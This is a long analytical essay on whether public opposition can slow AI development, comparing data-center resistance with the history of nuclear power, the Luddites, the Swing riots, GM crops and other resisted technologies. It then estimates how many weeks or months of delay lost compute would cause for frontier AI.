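A reactor that breaks down or needs repairs produces less electricity, so output is a rough measure of how well the plants ran. American reactors produced 65% of their maximum possible output in 1978, 58% in 1979 and 90% in 2002. For a fleet the size of 2002's, the gain since 1978 equaled the output of about 30 extra reactors. Total nuclear output nearly tripled between 1978 and 2002, although utilities ordered no reactors after 1978. Safety rules probably explain only part of the improvement. Makarin and colleagues cite research finding that deregulation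 of electricity markets in the late 1990s also made plants more efficient, with no detectable loss of safety.

But when companies build fewer new reactors, they can also keep old ones running longer. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, democracies kept reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that these older plants had more accidents. Opposition to new plants may therefore have made nuclear power less safe in some countries, even as regulators made each plant safer than it would otherwise have been.

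### The return of public support

Americans remained doubtful about nuclear power for decades. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% favored it, according to Rosa. *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported a different poll that year in which 45% supported the use of nuclear energy, down 10 points from 1989. Gallup found 62% in favor in 2010 but 44% in 2016, five years after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

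By 2026 support had recovered. The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reports that 77% favored nuclear energy, equal to the highest figure in that series, though only 30% were strongly in favor. Bisconti's firm specializes in research on nuclear energy. The results add up to 100%, so undecided people apparently had to choose a side or were left out of the total.

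The change is visible at Three Mile Island itself. The accident did not damage Unit 1, which stands next to the reactor that melted down. Unit 1 restarted in 1985 and ran until September 2019, when its owner closed it because it could not compete with cheap natural gas. Physics Today notes that its license was valid until 2034. Constellation Energy now plans to restart it as the Crane Clean Energy Center and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centers.

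The plant was not yet running in autumn 2026. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported on September 28 that the NRC had found no significant environmental impact. The company had also asked the NRC for an exemption and three license amendments. The company has a $1 billion federal loan, says the project is ahead of schedule and expects the plant to deliver 835 megawatts in 2027. In June, the federal energy regulator, FERC, let the company take over 760 megawatts of grid connection rights from another plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

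The Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) reports that companies are trying to restart three closed plants. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning began. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts the three plants' combined output at 2.25 gigawatts, little more than twice what Project Jarvis alone might have used.

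Regulators have become faster too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of the first small modular reactor in the United States, at Clinch River in Tennessee, after a 14-month review (NRC 2026). Makarin and colleagues had put the usual approval time at six to seven years. But reactors are still expensive, even with support and permits. The estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction, and the final cost was higher.

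### How far the comparison with AI goes

Reactors and data centers both need a fixed site and local cooperation, and in both cases a majority already opposed having one nearby before any major accident. The county stopped the Shoreham plant even though it had no authority to license it, and a county that controls water, roads or zoning could do the same to a data center. But an AI company can apply in another state, while a utility serves a particular area and can't easily build elsewhere. Data centers also take much less time to build, so governments have fewer chances to change the rules during construction.

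Nuclear power's growth depended on dozens of utilities continuing to order reactors, and most of them needed state regulators' permission to charge customers for the cost. Only a few companies build frontier AI, and they set their own prices, so they can probably survive delays that would have bankrupted a utility. A government can also supervise or protect a few companies more easily than dozens, as France protected its nuclear industry. Nuclear orders collapsed when expected demand failed to appear, while the public still favored nuclear power. If AI follows the same pattern, disappointing revenue would threaten data center construction more than protests would.

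Utilities that canceled reactors could burn coal instead, and their customers hardly noticed. A company that can't get enough compute to train a larger model has no such substitute, so it has more reason than a utility did to fight when a project is refused. It can also look for sites abroad or find ways to use its chips more efficiently. AI also faces no obvious counterpart to the fossil fuel industry, which had both the money and a strong motive to turn public fear into votes.

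Opposition to nuclear power plants did not stop the US Navy from building nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. Military demand could protect AI even more, because the same chips and models can serve soldiers and civilians. A government that considers frontier development vital to national security may let towns refuse ordinary data centers while finding land and power for the ones that frontier development needs most.

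The largest difference between nuclear power and AI may be speed. A reactor can run for 40 years or more, so nuclear output kept growing long after orders stopped. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a lasting halt to data center construction would affect frontier development much sooner. But opponents of nuclear power also had more time. Sixteen years passed between the peak in orders in 1973 and the closure of Shoreham. If transformative AI is only a few years away, a movement that builds that slowly would have little effect on whether companies develop it, though it could still influence the rules they work under.

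## Machine-breaking, genetically modified crops and other resisted technologies

Nuclear power declined for several reasons, so that case alone can't show when public resistance holds a technology back for long. Resistance to other technologies has had very different results. English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s and mostly lost within a few years, while opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops have kept nearly all of them out of European fields since the late 1990s.

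### The Luddites

In 1811, hosiery workers in the English Midlands began breaking the frames on which they knitted stockings, in the name of an imaginary leader called Ned Ludd. Wool workers in Yorkshire and cotton weavers in Lancashire followed in 1812. In the Midlands, at least 100 attacks destroyed about 1,000 of the 25,000 frames. Smaller waves of frame-breaking continued until early 1817.

Griffin argues in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that most machine-breakers objected to what machines did to their work and wages, though "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes new technology. The stocking frames that Midlands workers broke had been invented more than 200 years earlier, and the workers mostly broke them to put pressure on their employers. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". Unions were illegal and few workers could vote, so they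 had few other ways to bargain.

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had when he began fighting Napoleon's army in Portugal in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged more than 30 Luddites that year and the next. The workers did win some short-lived concessions. Nottingham employers raised wages and stopped making cheap stockings cut from larger pieces of cloth, and some Yorkshire firms stopped using shearing frames.

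Resistance lasted longer in the West Country, where riots between 1799 and 1802 kept one type of wool-finishing machine out until after 1815. But workers who kept machines out of their own district could still lose their jobs to machines in another. Yorkshire mechanized and took much of the trade. Griffin describes a similar decline in Essex and East Anglia, where competition from Yorkshire's machines almost wiped out a once huge cloth industry.

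French machine-breakers had more effect than English ones. In September 1789, a crowd in Troyes killed the mayor, whom placards had accused of favoring machines. The city banned mechanized spinning the next day, although this put at least 800 people out of work. Local manufacturers made no large investments in machinery for about ten years. During the revolution, French factory owners could not count on the army to protect them, as English owners could. War and political turmoil also discouraged investment in France, so fear of workers can explain only part of the difference.

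### The Swing riots

Farm laborers were more successful. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of their winter income, and a horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830, laborers in Kent began destroying the machines. Over the next two years, more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest took place across 45 counties, many of them after threatening letters signed "Swing".

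In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched newspaper advertisements and farm surveys for mentions of threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes where they found one and 13.6% in the rest. This comparison could be misleading because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, and places with machines may have had other grievances.

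To get around this problem, Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew less often on heavy clay. If soil affected unrest only through the machines, then

effect of one machine = (difference in riots between heavy and light soil) / (difference in machines)

Other things equal, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.218 fewer riots and 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 6.4 extra riots for each recorded machine.

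The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too high, because most machines were never mentioned in a newspaper. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these (11%) had advertisements that mentioned one. If the same was true elsewhere, there were about nine machines for each one recorded, and each machine led to about 6.4 × 0.11, or 0.7 riots. This is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish. The method would fail if soil affected unrest other than through threshing machines, but parishes with light soil had not been more riotous before 1830.

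Machines provoked less unrest where workers had other ways to make a living. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land, which laborers had used to keep animals.

The authorities were lenient at first. Griffin reports that a Kent court sentenced the first machine-breakers to four days in jail, although it could have sent them to Australia for seven years. Laborers elsewhere took this as vindication, and the protests spread. The army eventually restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only 19.

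The riots seem to have slowed adoption. Farmers across much of southern England used far fewer threshing machines for a generation or more afterwards. *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), an earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's study, reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. The conclusions of the published version don't repeat this claim, so it deserves some caution.

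Farmers may also have had little reason to defend the machines. Labor was cheap, and the radical journalist William Cobbett wrote after the riots that threshing machines were not profitable. Some small farmers, who couldn't afford a machine, gained when their larger neighbors lost theirs. In 1822, a farmer in Norfolk had bribed men to break a threshing machine.

The riots may have had more effect on politics than on farming. Caprettini and Voth cite research that credits the riots with helping to bring about institutional reform, including the Great Reform Act of 1832. That law gave many middle-class men the vote but left out farm laborers.

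### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European governments approved several GM crops in the 1990s, then approved no new ones between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the European Union (EU) had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. Because a company couldn't sell a new GM crop without approval, the governments could keep new crops off the market without passing a ban.

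Genetically modified soybeans reached Europe at a bad time, in the autumn of 1996. That March, after years of reassuring the public, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people. The soybeans were easier for farmers to grow, but they offered shoppers no obvious benefit in return for a risk that officials again said was small.

Supermarkets turned this distrust into a commercial barrier. Two British chains had sold a clearly labeled GM tomato purée since 1996, and it sold well because it was cheap. But in 1999, after campaigns by Greenpeace and other groups, the main chains removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. This cost them little because they could buy non-GM soy from Brazil. A few companies thus decided for tens of millions of shoppers, including many who had no strong opinion.

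Since 2004, EU rules have required a label on food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient is GM. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed don't need one, and Europe still imports large amounts of GM soy to feed its livestock. Resistance lasted where shoppers could identify GM food and avoid it at little cost, but not where farmers needed cheap protein for their animals.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Three years later, a WTO panel found that the EU had caused undue delay and that six countries had banned GM products without adequate risk assessments. It did not rule on whether the products were safe. European farmers still planted few GM crops after the ruling, because supermarkets did not want them and many governments remained opposed. In 2015 the EU let its members ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and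 17 countries and parts of two others opted out. The only GM crop now grown in the EU is a type of maize that was approved in 1998 and is grown mostly in Spain and Portugal.

Much of the industry left Europe. In 2012, the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops solely for Europe. More than 90% of American soybeans and maize are now GM.

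The new rules probably did not make Europeans much safer. They make it easier to trace and recall a harmful product. But in 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones, so there may have been little harm to prevent.

In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that the existing GM rules also cover plants made with gene editing, a newer technology that often makes only small changes to a plant's own DNA. Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026) reports that approval under these rules could take over 10 years and cost up to €10 million.

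The European Parliament loosened the rules for gene-edited plants on June 17, 2026. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) explains that plants equivalent to conventional ones will get a simplified procedure, while other gene-edited plants stay under an adapted version of the GM rules. Governments may still ban cultivation of the second group, and organic farmers can't use either group, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. The law took effect in July, with a two-year implementation period (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*).

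Supporters promoted the new plants as resistant to pests and a changing climate, which may appeal to more people than higher profits for farmers. But they didn't have to persuade Europeans to accept the older crops. *Review 606*, published by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, notes that the industry has been unable to roll back restrictions on those crops. After 28 years, supporters had more success exempting a new category of plants than repealing the old rules.

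### A supersonic airliner, human cloning and a balloon

The United States began developing a supersonic airliner in 1963, with the government paying most of the cost. In 1964, officials tested the public's tolerance by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, producing 1,253 sonic booms in about six months. More than a quarter of residents told interviewers they could not learn to live with the noise. Residents and environmentalists then lobbied Congress to stop the project, as did economists who thought the plane would lose money, and Congress ended the funding in March 1971.

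Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, and the Soviet Union built its own supersonic airliner. But the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, which left Concorde with few profitable routes. Only 14 entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. Supersonic airliners were relatively easy to oppose because ordinary jets were much cheaper to fly. The campaign against them also benefited science, because fears about the ozone layer led the US government to fund a large study of the upper atmosphere. The overland ban had been in place for more than 50 years when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in June 2025.

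Human cloning met opposition almost as soon as it seemed possible. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and dozens of countries later banned cloning to produce a child. Many scientists supported the restrictions, partly because the technique was unreliable. The Scottish team had produced one live lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs.

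No one is known to have cloned a person since. Animal cloning continued, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. But few people want a cloned child enough to break the law, and infertile couples have other treatments. In 2006 and 2007, researchers found a way to turn ordinary cells into cells similar to embryonic stem cells, which removed one of the main medical reasons to clone human embryos. The restrictions have probably prevented miscarriages and serious birth defects.

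Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon from northern Sweden in 2021 to test equipment for a later experiment that would release up to about two kilograms of particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected more to the idea of geoengineering than to the flight. The project's independent advisory committee recommended suspending it, and Harvard ended it in 2024.

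Less cautious groups continued this work. In 2022, the founder of an American startup released balloons containing sulfur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response. Another startup, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025. The Harvard project was unusually easy to stop because it had created a committee to hear objections, so the protest may have moved work from a university to companies that disclose less.

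| Technology | Who objected | What gave them leverage | How long restraint lasted | Where work went | Effect on safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textile machines | Skilled workers | Breaking machines | Mostly months or a few years | Other districts | Not the aim |
| Threshing machines | Farm laborers, some small farmers | Breaking machines, arson | About a generation in much of southern England | Little sign that it moved | Not the aim |
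| GM crops in Europe | Shoppers, environmental groups, governments | Approvals, supermarkets | 28 years so far for most crops | Mainly the Americas | Better tracing, little proven benefit |
| US supersonic airliner | Residents, environmentalists, economists | Public funding, then a flight ban | More than 50 years | Britain, France, the Soviet Union | Less noise, more research on ozone |
| Cloning a child | Scientists, religious groups, governments | Laws, funding, professional rules | Almost 30 years so far | Animal cloning continued | Probably prevented harm |
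| Geoengineering balloon | Saami Council, environmental groups | Advisory committee | Permanent for this project | Startups | Possibly worse |

### Why resistance lasts or fades

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). A problem exists before the public notices it. Then some event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. Enthusiasm fades as people realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. They become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to a newer issue. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, but laws and agencies created when attention was at its peak keep operating.

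Downs's last stage fits GM crops and supersonic flight well. Neither was often in the news by 2010, but the labels, approval rules and flight ban remained. The Swing rioters won no law against threshing machines. They got farmers to hold back only while the farmers were afraid and labor was cheap, so this restraint was likely to weaken as either changed. On this account, whether public anger produces a rule that someone would have to repeal matters more than how long the anger lasts.

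Calestous Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) covers about 600 years of disputes over technologies such as coffee, margarine, refrigeration and recorded music. Juma argues that people resist the loss of income, identity or power more than they resist novelty itself. For example, organized dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax margarine in 1886, though it was not especially dangerous, and the tax lasted until 1950. Juma also argues that conflict is most likely when a small group gets the benefits and the risks are widely spread.

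Nearly all of the technologies Juma describes eventually became ordinary, which can make resistance look futile. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, warns that people forget technologies that nobody built. The resulting bias could be large. Suppose that 100 technologies met resistance and 30 of them failed because of it. If historians remember 90% of the 70 that succeeded and only 20% of the 30 that failed, they will know of 63 that succeeded and six that failed. Resistance will seem to have worked about 9% of the time, although the true figure is 30%.

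Maas collected cases in which people held back from developing a technology or gave it up. States considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs, and most ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons meant to spread "death dust". Inventors in England neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries, partly because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned the machines. Maas has since listed about 160 candidate cases, though many need further study.

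A list of abandoned technologies has the opposite bias, since some would have failed without any resistance. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that gasoline cars were more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are a simpler explanation. Such a list also can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Public pressure mattered in only a few of Maas's cases. Governments often abandoned technologies because of cost, infighting or doubts that they would work.

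AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* avoids some of these problems by looking only for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would mostly affect others. The supersonic airliner is a doubtful case because it would probably have lost money, as are cloning a child, which offered little profit, and the Harvard balloon, which offered none. GM crops in Europe qualify more clearly, since farmers elsewhere found them worth growing. Even there, supermarkets that dropped them were also protecting their own sales. Applied strictly, the definition leaves few examples of the public making an industry give up something valuable.

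### How AI compares

The longest-lasting restraints on these technologies began where developers needed someone's approval or money to continue. A European seed company needed approval for each new crop, and the supersonic airliner needed public funding every year. English factory owners needed neither, so workers had to keep attacking machines that the army protected. AI companies are in between because they generally don't need permission to train a model but do need it to build many data centers. The US government also gained some influence over model releases in 2026.

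Restraint also lasted longer where people had a cheap substitute. Farmers could thresh by hand, supermarkets could buy ordinary soy and airlines could fly slower jets. For many tasks, the substitute for AI is human labor, as it was for threshing machines. But a company that refuses to use AI may lose business to one that does, as the cloth makers of East Anglia did. If AI greatly reduces costs, companies will be under strong pressure to use it.

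None of the lasting restraints in the table required a country to give up something its military badly wanted. The 1973 flight ban, for example, exempted military jets. Some of Maas's cases show that governments can forgo promising weapons, but a country that abandoned a nuclear program could often rely on an ally's protection. AI's military uses therefore make lasting restraint less likely.

When a technology's gains go mostly to a few companies, those companies have a reason to lobby for it, but everyone else has less reason to accept its risks. GM seed companies stood to gain a lot, but they lost in Europe because shoppers stood to gain so little. AI is less vulnerable in this respect, since half of Americans told Ipsos that it was good for them personally. Data centers are more like GM soy, since they offer their neighbors little in return for the drawbacks.

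Caprettini and Voth warn that rapid job losses concentrated in particular regions can quickly lead to unrest. AI layoffs have been few and scattered so far, but if AI suddenly replaced most of the workers in a town's main industry, they might react more like the English farm workers who rioted and broke threshing machines in 1830.

Visible sites make protest easier to organize. Laborers knew which barns held threshing machines, and campaigners could find a field of GM maize or a balloon launch. But the table suggests that visibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance to succeed. Cloning takes place in laboratories, out of public view, and scientists' own rules help to enforce the restraint. The Luddites could see the machines and still lost. AI data centers are very visible, but a finished model is a set of files that a company can run in another state or country.

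Maas names three other features that seem to have helped actors restrain themselves: a long and uncertain path to any payoff with no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in control, and public aversion. In 2022, he judged that AI had these features weakly or not at all. The first two are still mostly missing, because AI companies sell each new model and compete with each other. Public aversion has grown greatly in the United States since then, but much less in many of the countries where companies could build instead.

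## Estimates of how far opposition delays frontier AI

Developers canceled some data center projects in 2025 after local opposition. Even if nobody had replaced those projects, the cancellations would have delayed frontier AI by about three weeks. That estimate is rough, and cancellations came faster in 2026. But to delay frontier AI by years, opponents would have to permanently slow the growth of compute rather than remove some of it once.

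### From lost compute to lost time

Suppose a company's compute multiplies by *g* every year, and the company loses a share *s* of it. If the remainder keeps growing at the same rate, the company reaches every later level of compute *d* years late, where

(1 − s) × g^d = 1, so d = −ln(1 − s) / ln(g)

and ln is the natural logarithm. With compute tripling every year, losing 20% costs 0.20 years, or about 2.4 months.

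| Share of compute lost | Delay if compute grows 2.5× a year | 3× a year | 4× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.7 months | 0.6 months | 0.4 months |
| 10% | 1.4 months | 1.2 months | 0.9 months |
| 20% | 2.9 months | 2.4 months | 1.9 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 7.6 months | 6.0 months |

These growth rates cover the range seen recently. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading companies' compute spending has grown faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year and calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with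 $433 million in all of 2023.

The delays are short because a company growing this fast has much less compute now than it will have soon. If its compute triples in a year, two-thirds of what it has at the end of the year is new.

Heatmap counted at least 4.7 gigawatts of projects canceled in 2025, about 6% of the US capacity that Wood Mackenzie listed as under active development. If frontier developers lost 6% of their compute as a result, they would be delayed by about three weeks, assuming compute grows threefold a year. If cancellations continued for a full year at the pace of early 2026, they would reach 14 gigawatts, or about 18% of that capacity, and a proportional loss of compute would delay developers by about two months.

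Both estimates are probably too high for the projects they cover, because developers often build elsewhere and many of the canceled sites would never have held frontier AI. But they leave out sites that developers avoided, projects that opponents only delayed, and statewide freezes like the one in Texas.

Dollar figures can overstate the loss. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle*, reports that the largest US technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026. The $130 billion of projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter equals 18% of that. But the $130 billion covered several years of construction, and many of the projects were only delayed.

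The formula also assumes that a loss doesn't affect later growth. If opponents block 20% of a company's planned compute every year while the plans themselves keep tripling annually, the company is always 2.4 months late. But if each loss also reduces the revenue that pays for the next expansion, the company triples from a smaller base each time. Its compute then grows 2.4-fold a year (3 × 0.8) instead of tripling, and a hundredfold increase takes 13 months longer.

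Repeated opposition matters most to companies that are short of money, because a company with plenty of cash can pay for extra sites in case some are refused.

### How far ahead companies choose their sites

Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. Small projects can rent chips immediately, but larger ones have to wait for buildings, and the largest have to wait for new chip factories.

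| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

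There are large exceptions. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data center, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion project is likely to take four or five years.

A data center that a county refuses in late 2026 would typically have started running between late 2027 and 2029, so the backlash of 2026 can do little to slow models that companies train in 2027. If transformative AI arrives before the refused data centers would have opened, the refusals won't have delayed it.

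Lead times can also slow growth without any opposition. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion at once, because nobody knows whether it will be profitable. Epoch AI expects them to fund smaller steps and check the returns after each one, so longer lead times would delay funding for the next step. Epoch AI calculated that at the growth rate of mid-2025, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would push this back to about 2035.

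Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be much smaller, and it was hard to see by late 2026. Bogaart and colleagues found some signs of slower growth since 2024, but these were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips.

If Epoch AI is right about investors, opponents could cause more delay by slowing every project than by stopping a few. If compute triples every year, it grows tenfold in about 2.1 years. If hearings and lawsuits added six months to each tenfold step, compute would grow only about 2.4-fold a year. Six-month delays would probably not slow growth more than this, because companies that develop many sites at once don't wait for one to finish before starting the next.

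### Opposition compared with power, chips and money

There doesn't seem to be a public estimate that divides lost capacity between local opposition and shortages of power, chips or money. Such a division would be hard to make because a company needs all of them at once:

usable compute = the smallest of what its sites and power, its chips, and its money allow

Suppose a company has sites and power for 8 gigawatts of data centers, chips for 6 and money for 10. If opponents block 1.5 gigawatts of sites, the company loses nothing, because the remaining 6.5 gigawatts are still more than its chips can fill. If they block 3 gigawatts, it can build only 5 and loses 1. Counting blocked projects would put that loss at 3 gigawatts, three times the true figure.

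Opposition could also make a mild power shortage severe, because residents often fight power lines and gas turbines as well as data centers. In that case, attributing the delay to either opposition or the shortage alone would make little sense.

Forecasts suggest that a shortage of money alone could slow frontier AI far more than canceled projects have. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen if compute grew more slowly for years. It measures progress by AI's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The research group METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

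In the model, time horizon depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A measures how efficiently algorithms use it. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which also need compute. If compute and time horizon have both grown at steady rates, it follows that

growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of compute

where *c* is a constant and the growth rates are logarithmic, like the ln(g) in the delay formula. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

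A lasting fall in compute growth from threefold to twofold a year would reduce the logarithmic growth rate by 37%. If threefold growth goes with a doubling time of seven months, twofold growth goes with one of about 11 months. A hundredfold increase in compute would take 6.6 years instead of 4.2, a delay of about two and a half years. A one-time loss of half of all compute would set growth back by less than eight months.

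To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers had used much the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single straight line on a logarithmic scale explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon, and 95% after a correction for how well the training data matched each model's size. However, the test covered only two families, and the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models.

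Whitfill and colleagues then based a forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In their forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The slowdown delays an 80% success rate by seven years. The forecast does not include any effect of protests, and its delays are many times longer than the two months estimated above.

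The forecast assumes that compute limits research more than the number of researchers does. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software so fast that progress accelerates without more chips. If AI researchers can make much better use of each experiment, slower growth in compute will cause less delay than the forecast implies.

### Better algorithms and better tools

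AI developers could make up for lost compute by using the rest more efficiently. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute by about 3.5 each year. If the amount of compute also triples in a year, effective compute grows about 10.5-fold.

How much algorithmic progress shortens the delay depends on whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate with less compute. If they would, the growth rate in the delay formula is 10.5, and losing 20% of compute delays the company by only 1.1 months. If algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows, the same loss also leaves the company with worse algorithms than it would have had. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the two effects together bring the delay back to the original 2.4 months.

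Some people argue that limits on data centers affect only half of what makes an AI system capable. Data centers determine how much computation is available for training a model and for running it when it answers. But developers also improve the software that lets a model use tools, the instructions and documents it receives, and the programs that check its work, most of which are text files and ordinary code. A company that couldn't train a larger model could still get more useful work out of its existing one, and a moratorium on data centers would do little to prevent that.

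The main reply is that improving algorithms and tools takes compute too. Developers have to run a model many times to find out whether a new tool helps, and teams of AI agents use a lot of compute. Some algorithms also become valuable only at a large scale. Researchers at MIT FutureTech found that replacing an LSTM, an older type of neural network, with a modern transformer made training 6.3 times as efficient at one small scale, but 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. A company limited to small experiments might have rejected the better design.

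The reply seems stronger for new models than for new tools. A simulation based on a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that a company's progress would be about six times slower if it had only a tenth of its research compute and could not add more. Progress would slow much less if algorithms did not need compute, and would be ten times slower if nothing could replace compute.

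### Moving compute from customers to research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an illustrative example of how a leading company might divide its compute. They assign 64% to making models more capable, through training and experiments, and 19% to serving customers. Another 7% is idle, and most of the rest goes to safety research and checks for misuse.

With this split, a company that lost 10% of its compute could protect all of its research by cutting the compute it uses to serve customers by about half. That would reduce the revenue it needs for the next data center. A 20% loss would exceed all the compute it uses to serve customers, so research would have to shrink.

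Serving customers more efficiently could free compute for research. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company with flat customer demand could move about 8% of its total compute to research. But demand is growing quickly and may use up the savings.

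Companies can also shift compute from other research to training for a while. Epoch AI expects that they could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two more years, even if their total compute grew more slowly. If the total grew 2.2-fold a year, the share used for training would have to more than double each year, so companies couldn't sustain this pace. Until then, a shortage of data centers might not reduce the size of new models, but researchers would have less compute for experiments.

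### Building somewhere else

A data center used for training doesn't need to be near the model's users, so a developer can look for a site almost anywhere with enough power. Bove reports that data centers already cluster in places with permissive rules, such as Virginia and Texas. A pause across one of these states therefore closes off many of the sites developers turn to when a town refuses them.

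If a developer loses a site after a year of work, moving to a new one may delay that data center by a year. But the company as a whole falls behind by much less. For example, if the data center would have provided 10% of the company's compute, the delay formula gives about five weeks, and the company can catch up when the replacement opens.

Moving abroad would be harder at the scale American companies now need. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Other countries have the remaining 18%, so they would have to double their capacity to replace a quarter of America's. US export controls on advanced chips also give the federal government some influence over where companies build.

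A modest loss of American compute would leave the United States well ahead of China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If opposition reduced American compute by 20%, the United States would still have about seven times as much. A lasting difference in growth rates would matter more. If American compute doubled each year and Chinese compute tripled, China would close the ninefold gap in about five and a half years.

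Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants, but very large plants take two to three years to build and can also attract opposition. On-site power is therefore most useful where the grid, rather than local opposition, is causing the delay.

### Why a six-week training delay postponed AI by days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and often largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) excerpts the announcement, in which Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

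The effect on AI progress was probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

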